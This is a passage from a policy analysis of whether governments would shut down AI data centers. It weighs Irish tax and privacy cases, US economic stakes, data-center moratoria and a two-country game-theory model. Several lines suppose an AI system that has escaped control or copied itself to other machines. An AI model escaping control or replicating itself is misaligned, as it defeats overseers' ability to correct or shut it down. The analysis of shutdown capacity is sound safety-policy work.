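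Ireland and Apple both appealed. Ireland was slow to collect the money during the appeals, and in 2017 the Commission said it would take the government to court over the delay. Apple finished paying into a holding account in 2018. The EU's General Court sided with Ireland and Apple in 2020, but the higher Court of Justice overturned that judgment in September 2024. The ruling added about €10.9 billion to Revenue's total in 2024 and €1.7 billion in 2025, so most of the money has now reached the Irish treasury.

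Ireland appealed in 2016 instead of taking the €13 billion from Apple, so its next budget was not its only concern. It said it had applied its own tax law correctly, had given Apple no special deal, and did not want the EU deciding national tax questions. These were serious arguments, since one EU court accepted the appeal. Ireland also had an obvious interest in assuring other multinationals that it would not reopen their tax bills years later. Both the arguments and this interest favored an appeal, so it's hard to tell how much each influenced the decision.

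Either way, Ireland was willing to give up a very large sum to keep its reputation with investors. This suggests it would be reluctant to disconnect a major company's facility on thin evidence. But Apple's underpayment of tax put nobody in danger, so the case can't show how Irish ministers would weigh that reputation against a threat to public safety.

The Apple tax case shows that companies may react less badly than a government fears. Estimates suggest Apple was still among Ireland's top three taxpayers after it lost, and corporation tax receipts, excluding the money from the case, rose 17% in 2025. But Ireland had spent eight years fighting the order to collect that money, so companies had little reason to blame it for the outcome.

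### The Data Protection Commission

Ireland also regulates many of these companies on behalf of the rest of the EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, a company's lead regulator is normally the one in the country where it has its main European base. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for Meta, Google, TikTok and X, among others.

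Critics of the DPC, including the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, accused it of letting cases against these companies drag on for years. In 2021 the European Parliament called for legal proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the law properly. Helen Dixon, who led the DPC until 2024, replied that investigations of this size are complex and must survive court challenges. She also pointed out that her office had issued two-thirds of the fines across Europe in 2022.

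Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has imposed large fines, but other countries' regulators forced it to increase some of them. In December 2020 the DPC proposed to fine WhatsApp, which Meta owns, no more than €50 million. Other regulators objected, and the final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million. In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, the largest GDPR fine at the time. The DPC had wanted only to order Meta to stop the transfers, but the European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, insisted on the fine.

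By 2025 the DPC seemed to need less pressure to act. It fined TikTok €530 million that May over transfers of data to China, and no other regulator objected to its draft decision. The earlier criticism may have worked, or the DPC may have finished cases that were always going to take years. Fines are an imperfect test of whether Ireland would accept a loss, because the Irish state receives the money once the appeals are over.

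Two cases from 2024 are more relevant to whether a government would stop an AI system. In June Meta paused a plan to train its AI models on Europeans' public posts after the DPC asked it to. In August the DPC applied to Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts collected between May and the start of August, and made that commitment permanent in September.

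Ireland's Data Protection Commission got Meta and X, two powerful companies with European headquarters in Dublin, to hold back AI work, and it took X to court over a privacy complaint to do so. Neither step hurt Ireland much. The companies kept their offices and data centers running, and Meta went ahead with its training in 2025 after making changes. Still, the case against X suggests that dependence has not made every Irish institution timid.

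### Who made Ireland act?

Outside pressure was decisive in the Apple case, and it explains the size of the WhatsApp fine and why Meta was fined at all. But an Irish regulator stopped grid connections because the country was short of electricity, not because of outside pressure. The DPC took X to court without an order from Brussels, although by then other EU countries had been criticising it for years.

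The elected government tried hardest to avoid a confrontation in the Apple case. The CRU and the DPC are independent bodies with narrower duties, and neither has to balance the state's budget. So whether Ireland would disconnect a facility may depend heavily on who has the authority to order it. A regulator responsible for network safety would have less reason to hesitate than a finance minister who needs the €18.8 billion.

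EU rules could also make the decision easier for ministers. The European Commission is already working on minimum performance standards for data centers, including existing ones, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026). These standards concern energy rather than dangerous AI, but if the EU ever ordered a shutdown, Irish ministers could likewise tell the company that they had no choice. However, the Apple case took eight years to settle, and ministers facing a runaway AI system in a Dublin data center might have to act before the EU had decided anything.

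## How many jobs and how much growth would a national government put at risk?

The United States has more at stake than Ireland because it is home to the largest AI facilities and the companies that own them. A shutdown there could reduce investment, push down share prices and hurt the lenders who financed the buildings. But most of these losses would come from companies deciding to build less, and very little of the growth depends on any one building continuing to operate.

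### What the companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, says the total for the year could reach $740 billion. That is a little over 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Amazon plans to spend the most, about $220 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

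Some of this money goes to other countries, and some has nothing to do with AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Amazon also owns many warehouses. But the companies increasingly lease data centers that other firms build, and their own capital spending doesn't include those.

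In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Furman avoids some of these problems by counting US spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them. He puts it at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, already more than the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Goldman Sachs expects AI spending to reach nearly 4% of GDP by the end of 2027 (*AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*, 2026).

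### Why the growth is smaller than the spending

GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $1 billion on an American data center, including $750 million on imported computers, statisticians count the full $1 billion as investment and then subtract the $750 million as imports. The spending therefore adds $250 million to American GDP.

Soto and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimate AI's contribution to GDP growth from spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers. Their method is roughly to multiply each category's share of GDP by its growth rate, so spending worth 1% of GDP that grows by 40% a year adds about 0.4 percentage points. They then adjust for trade in computers and parts, counting only part of that trade because consumers buy some of the imported computers.

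Subtracting imports sharply reduces AI's measured contribution to growth in some quarters. In late 2025, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to annualized growth before imports were subtracted and 0.14 points after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after imports, about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth. By the third quarter, imports were again offsetting roughly all of the investment, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

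*How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, by Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, finds that over a full year technology investment accounts for 50% of growth on the broadest definition and 36% on a narrower one that subtracts imports. He settles on about a third. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, Goldman Sachs economists said AI investment made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025.

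Furman estimates how much smaller the economy would be without the boom, which is closer to what a government needs to know. He uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and assumes that companies import 75% of the extra equipment and construction. He finds that the buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year, and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people in a labor force of around 170 million. Including the rise in share prices doubles the effect on GDP to 0.6% and increases the effect on unemployment to about 0.3 points, or half a million people.

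These estimates leave out gains from workers using AI to produce more. Furman thinks such gains are just starting to appear, so the cost of losing AI could be much higher in a few years. But because of the import share, foreign suppliers would bear much of the loss in sales if American companies stopped building.

Officials may not use the careful estimates, however. The Spokesman-Review reports that Trump and his advisers took the higher estimates, which credited AI with half or more of growth, as a reason not to impede AI with regulation. A president who believes those estimates will be more reluctant to order a shutdown than one who believes Furman's, even though the actual economic risk is the same.

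The United Kingdom has much less to lose so far. In 2025 its government began designating AI Growth Zones, areas where it promises data center developers faster planning decisions and better access to electricity. It said one zone, in North East England, could attract up to £30 billion of private investment and create more than 5,000 jobs. Capital Economics, a research firm, estimates that AI added only about 0.1–0.2% to GDP in the UK and the euro area over the past year. A British minister who disconnected a facility would therefore mainly risk investment that has not yet arrived, and might fear for the country's reputation, as an Irish minister would.

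### Jobs before and after opening day

Most data center jobs are in construction and end when the building opens. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which evaluates policy for the state legislature, found in 2024 that about 1,500 people work on a typical site at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months. The finished building has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. If the construction crew averaged half its peak size, an 18-month project would provide as much work as the finished building does in more than 20 years.

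Disconnecting an AI campus would threaten construction jobs only if some buildings were already running while crews were still putting up others, because the owner might stop construction. The largest AI sites are the most likely to be partly running and partly under construction.

Opponents of tax breaks such as Virginia's sales tax exemption think the public gets a poor return on buildings with so few workers. The boom may also be taking workers and money from other industries. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, says the boom has made electricians harder to hire and delayed other construction. Furman finds that private investment outside data centers and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and that construction other than data centers, power and housing fell 13% over the past year.

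AI did not cause all of that decline. Knightley attributes part of the fall in construction to the end of federal support for semiconductor factories. But if some of the electricians and lenders found other projects, the country would lose less from a slowdown than the spending figures imply.

This is a better argument against subsidizing new data centers than for closing existing ones. By the time a building is running, the public has given up the sales tax on its first servers, and the construction workers have moved on. Closing it would save the state the cost of exempting future servers, but the state would also lose whatever tax the building pays.

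### Share prices, pensions and loans

Furman's results suggest that share prices account for about half of the boom's effect on the economy. Shareholders tend to spend more as they get richer, which economists call the wealth effect. Seven companies produced about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. Their financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since late 2022, so he gets about $500 billion of extra spending, or roughly $144 billion a year, which is 0.44% of GDP. He attributes the whole $33 trillion to enthusiasm for AI, which is surely too much. But Stephen Brown of Capital Economics reaches a similar figure of 0.5%, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Brown estimates that a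 20% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would turn this boost into an equal drag, taking a percentage point off growth.

Wall Street firms expect US growth of 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*. The fall in share prices that Brown considers would cut that to between 0.9% and 1.5%. He describes this as a sharp slowdown, not a recession.

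The losses would reach many people who have never bought shares in an AI company. Ramzanali notes that the seven largest technology companies make up 35% of the US stock market, so ordinary retirement funds hold a lot of their stock. When the dot-com bubble burst after 2000, seven in ten 401(k)s, the retirement accounts many American employers offer, lost at least a fifth of their value.

AI companies have also started to borrow heavily. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, says that until late 2025 the largest firms paid for nearly all their investment from their own earnings, which insulated the buildout from credit markets. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that hyperscalers are on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The companies' debts and other commitments, such as leases and guarantees,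 exceed $4 trillion.

Some of the money comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Ramzanali notes that these funds often invest on behalf of pension plans and life insurers. If a government closed a data center, its lenders might not be repaid, and lenders to similar projects could charge higher interest or refuse to lend. The Bank of England has warned that stress at one firm can affect financing for others, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The Bank also considers resilience to a loss of faith in AI a top priority for British finance. An American shutdown could therefore hurt Britain even if British facilities kept running.

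In November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week and then recovered part of it. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that the Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets. At Knightley's rate, a permanent loss of $4 trillion would reduce spending by about $60 billion, or 0.2% of a year's GDP. The episode offers some reassurance that the financial system can take a large shock, but prices recovered too soon to show how a lasting fall would affect companies that need to borrow.

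### Too big to fail, or too big to switch off?

A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels forced to rescue it. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, warns that the government may lose some of its power to protect security if any one AI provider becomes too big to fail. Officials would hesitate to impose a penalty or a shutdown that could bankrupt the company.

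Chipmakers and cloud companies have invested in AI developers, which use the money to buy chips and computing from them. Ramzanali worries that a problem at one of these companies could therefore spread quickly to the others. He thinks Congress should refuse to bail out AI companies or their lenders after a crash. If it does help them, he thinks it should demand something in return, such as public ownership of shares.

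A government could rescue a company and still switch off one of its systems. In 2008 the US government supported financial firms with trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases. It could do the same for an AI company's lenders while keeping a dangerous system disconnected. This would be expensive, and voters might hate it, but a company's financial importance doesn't prevent a government from shutting down its systems. The fear that a government wouldn't act would be more justified if the dangerous system were the company's main product, since a rescue would not bring back the revenue.

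### Which loss should officials fear?

Shutting down one site for a few days would barely affect national growth. The owner would still have the building and the chips, and nobody would need to cancel a construction project. Customers would suffer most, particularly any hospital or bank that had no backup. Companies already face this risk from accidental outages, and the Bank of England cited recent ones at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services when it warned financial firms not to rely on a single provider.

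A long closure of one site would hurt its owner and lenders much more, because AI chips lose value quickly whether or not anyone uses them. SpaceX recently raised $32 billion in a single debt deal to pay for access to chips, according to Bloomberg. A closure that wiped out an investment of that size would cost about 0.1% of GDP. The government could afford to compensate the lenders in full, which might be the cheapest way to keep other lenders calm.

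A fall in confidence across the sector would do far more damage than either. Furman estimates, using a model, that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower the year after if the buildout ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared. Ramzanali fears something closer to 2008, when nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs, because so much of the borrowing is hard to trace. Furman's estimate seems the better guide to an ordinary downturn, but a model built on decades of mostly normal data could easily miss a panic among lenders.

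So officials have most reason to fear the reaction to a shutdown, which they can influence. As with Loudoun's operators, much would depend on whether investors expected more shutdowns. An order that named one system, gave the reason and set conditions for restarting would probably frighten them less than an open-ended one. The shutdown also wouldn't be the only cause of the fall in share prices. News that an AI system had escaped control would alarm investors even if the government did nothing, and a system that kept causing damage would alarm them more.

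## When governments have restricted data centers, what did they restrict?

Several governments have already deliberately risked losing some investment by refusing to let companies build data centers. They did so mostly because of shortages of power, land and water, and they put almost no restrictions on data centers that were already running.

### Amsterdam

On July 11, 2019, the councils of Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers. The two places received the great majority of Dutch applications. Both councils used a preparatory decision, which freezes development while a new zoning plan is written. For one year, according to the official notice, Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), officials had to hold back building permits across the whole municipality and owners could not change how they used their land or buildings,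 with no right to object or appeal.

The councils had few other ways to refuse a developer. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that data centers fitted the existing zoning in many places and that the network companies Liander and TenneT were legally required to supply them with power. Haarlemmermeer was running short of grid capacity in some areas. Data centers used about 18% of its electricity and competed for space on its business parks, according to a later policy document from Gemeente Haarlemmermeer (2020).

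The halt did not affect projects already under way, according to *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019) by the Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade association. The association was also invited to help develop the new policy.

The councils lifted the stop after a year, and their new policy was much stricter about where companies could build than about how much. It allowed data centers in certain clusters and set limits on power and floor space, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Amsterdam resumes data center building after year's moratorium* (2020). Each municipality chose four areas. Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* puts the room for growth until 2030 at 670 megavolt-amperes (MVA) in Amsterdam and 750 in Haarlemmermeer, though Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations* gives only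 550 for Haarlemmermeer. Even with the lower figure, the two municipalities left room for about as much new capacity as all of Dublin's data centers had in operation in 2025.

The national government followed in 2022 with an interim decision on hyperscale data centers. Local authorities had to postpone building applications for them and could not grant any, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market* explains that the national decree exempts hyperscale sites that already existed or had permission when it took effect. Amsterdam has since published drafts of a tighter location policy, which also deals with new developments.

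The moratorium may have slowed the growth of Amsterdam's data center market. Almost five years later, DatacenterDynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* reported that companies were still feeling its effects and that Paris was about to overtake Amsterdam as Europe's third-largest market. Paris might have grown faster anyway, but the two councils clearly took a risk with a successful local industry.

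### Singapore

Singapore's national government imposed the country's restriction, so the officials who ordered it also had to answer for economic growth. In 2019 the government told the industry that it was temporarily pausing the growth of data centers. The Economic Development Board later explained that data centers use a lot of land, water and energy and add to the country's carbon emissions. Companies could still build facilities that the government had already authorized, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*.

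The pause ended in January 2022, when the trade minister, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament that the government would be more selective. He wanted data centers that used resources efficiently and served Singapore's "economic and strategic objectives" (Dunn, 2022, *Singapore's moratorium on new data center builds lifts, but what's next?*).

Companies in Singapore now compete for a fixed amount of capacity. The first round awarded about 80 megawatts (MW) to four operators, as EDB (2023) announced that July. A second round, for 200 MW, opened on December 1, 2025, according to Mallesons' *Singapore Launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA2)*. Together, the two rounds equal roughly a quarter of the capacity of the New Carlisle site in Indiana. Singapore has limited growth much more tightly than Amsterdam did, and for longer.

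Singapore's government considered what the computers would be used for, but it wanted more AI capacity. When it announced the second-round winners, it praised their plans to expand the country's computing for AI, work with local researchers and get at least half of their power from green energy, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Texas

Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had welcomed the AI industry, but on August 3, 2026, he told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center project seeking a connection before any could move forward. Companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests were for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Kern (2026), in *Texas’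 First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, quotes the head of the utility commission saying that a lot of this demand will not come to Texas.

Abbott acted through a letter to regulators and set no deadline. ERCOT paused its study of "Batch Zero", the first group of large users, each drawing at least 75 MW, that it planned to assess together. In *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn nevertheless told clients that the order was not a moratorium.

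The order had large gaps. It probably did not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Bavto's *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (2026) notes that it also did not automatically affect existing facilities.

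On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, again without a fixed end date, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). In October two advocacy groups noticed that the state's environmental agency was still letting some construction permits through. The agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story carried by La Nación.

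Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Less than two weeks later, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency resumed reviewing permits before ERCOT had published its findings. The first permit after the restart appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

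ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it a week later. The survey asked how much power and water each project would use and who controlled it. As of December 3, 95% of projects had responded, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let the state publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). If a state needs a months-long audit to learn who controls its planned data centers, officials might struggle to find out whom to call when a data center has to stop quickly.

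### New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul said in May 2026 that she was not considering a "flat-out moratorium". In June the state legislature passed a bill to stop state permits for a year for new data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). On July 14 Hochul announced a milder pause by executive order, and she made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign.

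New York Governor Hochul's order directs the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete applications to build or expand data centers of at least 50 MW, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). It pauses only certain environmental approvals and does not ban construction in general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026). It covers data centers that sell storage, cloud computing or content delivery to others, and exempts those designed for manufacturing, research or education, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* (2026). Whether the order covers a facility therefore depends partly on what the facility does, but a laboratory training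 a dangerous model might count as research and be exempt.

Voters supported the pause by two to one in an August poll. In another poll, only 2% of likely voters called AI data centers the most important issue in the race, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Few people seemed to care about the pause enough to make a large personal sacrifice for it. The industry could also tolerate it. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred Hochul's version to the legislature's bill. By late November she had not signed or vetoed that bill and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

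### How many American moratoria are there?

Nearly 500 American cities, towns and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centers by the end of September 2026, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*. The television station built its own database, which seems to include expired pauses. The number has risen quickly since June, when *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported just over 300 since 2023, the vast majority of them from 2026.

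Totals of local restrictions vary depending on whether they count only moratoria or all restrictions. In Indiana, at least 50 counties restrict data centers, according to WBAA's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026). Of those, 32 have passed moratoria, 14 have adopted rules, and four don't permit data centers at all.

Statewide moratoria are much rarer. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. Denver7 reports that statewide measures failed in other states too. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 15 states besides New York that were considering a ban or moratorium in October. IT Brew counted 26 because it also included other kinds of limits.

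Local moratoria have stopped very little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared them with records of thousands of projects. It found about 21 GW of planned data centers in the affected areas but expected delays to only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The firm expects US capacity to be 38 GW in 2027. Its count of delays leaves out the Texas permit pause, so the true delay may have been greater for a while.

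A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the project's site and type of use and is in force when the developer needs a permit. Michigan has 45 moratoria, but the places that passed them have almost no planned data center capacity. Guilford County in North Carolina scheduled a hearing on a pause although it had no data center applications. Pima County in Arizona adopted a 120-day pause that did not cover the two projects residents had complained about at meetings, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026).

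Some local governments also dropped restrictions quickly under pressure. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year moratorium in May and withdrew it two weeks later, after a developer whose project was still only planned sued for $100 million. In Indiana, however, several counties have replaced temporary pauses with permanent bans or new zoning rules.

| Place | Reason given | Facilities affected | Length | Outcome |
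|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | Power and space | New | One year from July 2019 | Growth in set areas, within power limits |
| Singapore | Land, water, energy and carbon | New, unless already authorized | 2019 to January 2022 | Companies compete for limited capacity |
| Texas | Grid reliability, water and effects on neighbors | New, if they need ERCOT or state permits | Grid approvals from August 2026; environmental permits from September to November | Permits resumed; incoming governor promises another pause |
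| New York | Energy use and the environment | New and expanding, at least 50 MW | One year from July 2026 | In force; stricter bill undecided in late November |
| Nearly 500 US localities | Mainly power, water, land and noise | Mostly new | 90 days to five years | Some expired, some extended or made permanent, a few withdrawn |

Loudoun's pause on new applications and Dublin's limits on grid connections fit the same pattern.

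### Restrictions on existing sites

A few of these measures affect companies that are already operating. New York's pause covers expansions. Denver's one-year moratorium came too late to stop a data center that CoreSite was building, but it delayed two more buildings planned for the same site. Both measures limit a company's growth in a place where it has already invested, but neither shuts down computers that are already running.

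A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, goes further by making companies that apply for a grid connection accept that they may be cut off in an emergency, Kern reports. This is the closest any of these governments has come to planning for disconnection. Disconnecting a facility on these terms is much easier than disconnecting one whose owner never agreed, because the company knows the condition before it spends any money and can buy generators or build elsewhere. A government worried about runaway AI could ask for the same kind of consent in advance. But the Texas condition concerns power shortages, and it would be less useful against an AI system whose facility has its own generators.

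### Reasons that involve AI

Concern about AI itself has played some part in the opposition. Oakland and San Francisco both approved moratoria in October 2026. Opponents in California cited power, water and pollution, but also worried that AI would eliminate jobs, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. A conservative group called Humans First toured the country that autumn to campaign against data centers. Worrying about losing jobs to AI is different from worrying about losing control of it, but people with either worry might welcome any legal reason to block a data center.

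The official reasons for these restrictions may understate how much people worry about AI, because a planning board can usually defend a decision about noise or water in court far more easily than one about what an AI model might do. Residents who fear AI therefore have good reason to talk about the water supply instead, and the record of a zoning hearing won't show which of them did so.

Local and state officials also have little authority over AI models, so their silence about dangerous systems is weak evidence that governments would ignore such systems. The federal government has more authority, and it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. But export controls restrict access to a product, which would not work against a system that was running without its developer's permission.

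## Does the work move elsewhere if one country acts first?

After Amsterdam stopped approving data centers, Paris nearly overtook it as a market. A government that disconnects an AI facility might lose business to another country in the same way. If the company then restarted a dangerous system abroad, the first country would have taken the economic loss and would still be exposed to the danger.

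A government that acts against AI facilities before other governments do can suffer a loss if computing jobs move to other countries. The size of that loss depends mostly on how fast the jobs can move and whether other governments follow.

### Minutes for a model, years for a building

Software moves fastest. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A large cloud company may not have to copy anything if it already runs the same model in several countries. Customers' data can take longer to move, especially if the law requires it to stay in one place.

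Chips and power connections take much longer. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) follows the construction of a campus in Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore. Land clearing began in June 2023, and the first 50 MW of computers were running by the end of 2024, up to 19 months later. The campus had 240 MW in January 2026 and reached its full size of 473 MW in October, about 40 months after clearing began, though Epoch inferred the October figure from how finished the buildings looked in April.

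In the first weeks after a disconnection, the work can only move to machines elsewhere that already have power, and there may be few of them. The credit rating agency Fitch puts Johor's operating capacity at 1,110 MW, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). Only 0.7% of the space in Johor's colocation centers, which rent room to other companies, is vacant. Even if that rate applied to all 1,110 MW, less than 8 MW would be free. Singapore's own data centers are more than 95% full.

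Johor has far more capacity planned. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) puts its future projects at 8,542 MW, but a company whose machines have just been shut off can't use a planned building. The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit 'time to power' bottleneck* reports that whether projects stay on schedule now depends on how long they wait for a grid connection.

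A large company could move work into more than its vacant space, because it could pause less valuable jobs in its other data centers. A system that needs only a few racks could restart almost at once, but a training run that fills a whole campus would displace a great deal of other work and might have to wait for new buildings. Disconnecting a campus could therefore delay dangerous training by many months.

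Somebody also has to want the work to move. A company that had lost control of its system would have little reason to start it again abroad. But if the system had already copied itself to other machines, the company's wishes wouldn't matter.

### Two countries and a shared danger

A simple example shows how work moving elsewhere could affect a government's decision. Suppose two countries host the same dangerous AI activity, and each would lose 10 units by disconnecting it. The activity does 100 units of harm in total, split equally between the two countries, and the harm ends if both disconnect it.

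If only one of the two countries acts, most of the work moves to the other, so total harm falls by just a tenth, from 100 to 90. Each country suffers 45 of that harm. The country that acted also loses 10 from the shutdown, for a total loss of 55. The other country gains 5 in new business, which reduces its loss to 40. The table shows these results and those for a total harm of 24.

| Total harm | Neither acts | A country acts alone | Only the other country acts | Both act |
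|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −50 | −55 | −40 | −10 |
| 24 | −12 | −20.8 | −5.8 | −10 |

When the harm is 100, each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If the other acts, a country loses 10 by acting too and 40 by holding back. If the other holds back, a country loses 55 by acting alone and 50 by also holding back. Both could therefore hold back and lose 50 each because neither trusted the other to act.

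Neither country needs to trust the other much, however. Acting makes a country 30 better off if the other joins in and 5 worse off if it doesn't, so acting is the better choice as long as the chance of the other joining is more than one in seven.

When the harm is 24, each country does better by holding back whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help. If a country expects the other to act, it loses 5.8 by holding back and taking the business, and 10 by acting too. If it expects the other to do nothing, it loses 12 by holding back and 20.8 by acting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would still do better by acting together, since each would lose 10 instead of 12.

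With the other numbers unchanged, the countries' incentives depend on the total harm as follows:

- Below 20, a shutdown isn't worth its cost even if both countries act.
- Between 20 and about 33, both would gain from acting together, but each would gain more by letting the other do it.
- Between about 33 and 200, each country acts if it is confident enough that the other will.
- Above 200, each country acts whatever the other does.

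Two governments facing a fairly small danger would need an agreement with penalties, because each could gain by breaking a promise. If the danger were larger, they would mainly need to reassure each other. The claim that the work would only move elsewhere is therefore a better excuse for tolerating a minor risk than a catastrophic one.

It also matters whether the countries decide at the same time. If one publicly disconnects its facilities when the harm is 100, the other will follow, because it would rather lose 10 than 40. The first country would be alone only until the second decided. But this works only if both governments believe the danger is that large. If the second thought the total harm was 24, it would keep its facilities running and take on the new customers.

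### What the example takes for granted

The most important assumption is that a country acting alone removes only a tenth of the harm. If the total harm were 100 and the country removed more than a fifth of it, it would save itself more than the 10 it lost by acting, so it would act whatever the other country did. A shortage of spare capacity elsewhere could easily raise the share above a fifth for the first year if the danger came from a very large training run. For a small system that can restart anywhere, even a tenth may be too optimistic.

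Even if a shutdown were more effective, a country acting alone against a small danger would still lose more than it gained. When the total harm is 24, a country that removed half of it would spare itself 6 but lose 10 by shutting down.

The harm might also fall unequally on the countries. If the second country expected to suffer only 15 of the 100, it would lose 8.5 by holding back after the first one acted, and 10 by acting too. So it would hold back, even though the world as a whole would be much safer if it acted.

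The gain of 5 is also a guess. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, estimates in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) that Malaysia captures only about 30% of the value added from data centers' capital spending, because most of the equipment is imported, but about 70% of the value added from their operating expenses. A country that attracts a new campus may therefore gain much less than the headline investment suggests, at least until the campus is running. If the work moves to a military rival, though, the country that acted first might care more about the rival's strategic gain than about its own lost business.

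In reality, far more than two countries could host the work. If even one refused to act, the work could continue there, provided that country had enough chips and power. An agreement would therefore need the governments of countries with a lot of spare capacity, but not every government.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's shutdown of Bitcoin mining shows what can happen when one country closes a large computing industry. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that process transactions in the digital currency and earn new coins in return. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates miners' locations using data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power.

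China's share of the world's bitcoin mining power was already falling before the government banned mining in June 2021. It dropped from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). In the month of the ban, the whole network's computing power dropped by 38%, and declared mining in mainland China fell to zero (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*).

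| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
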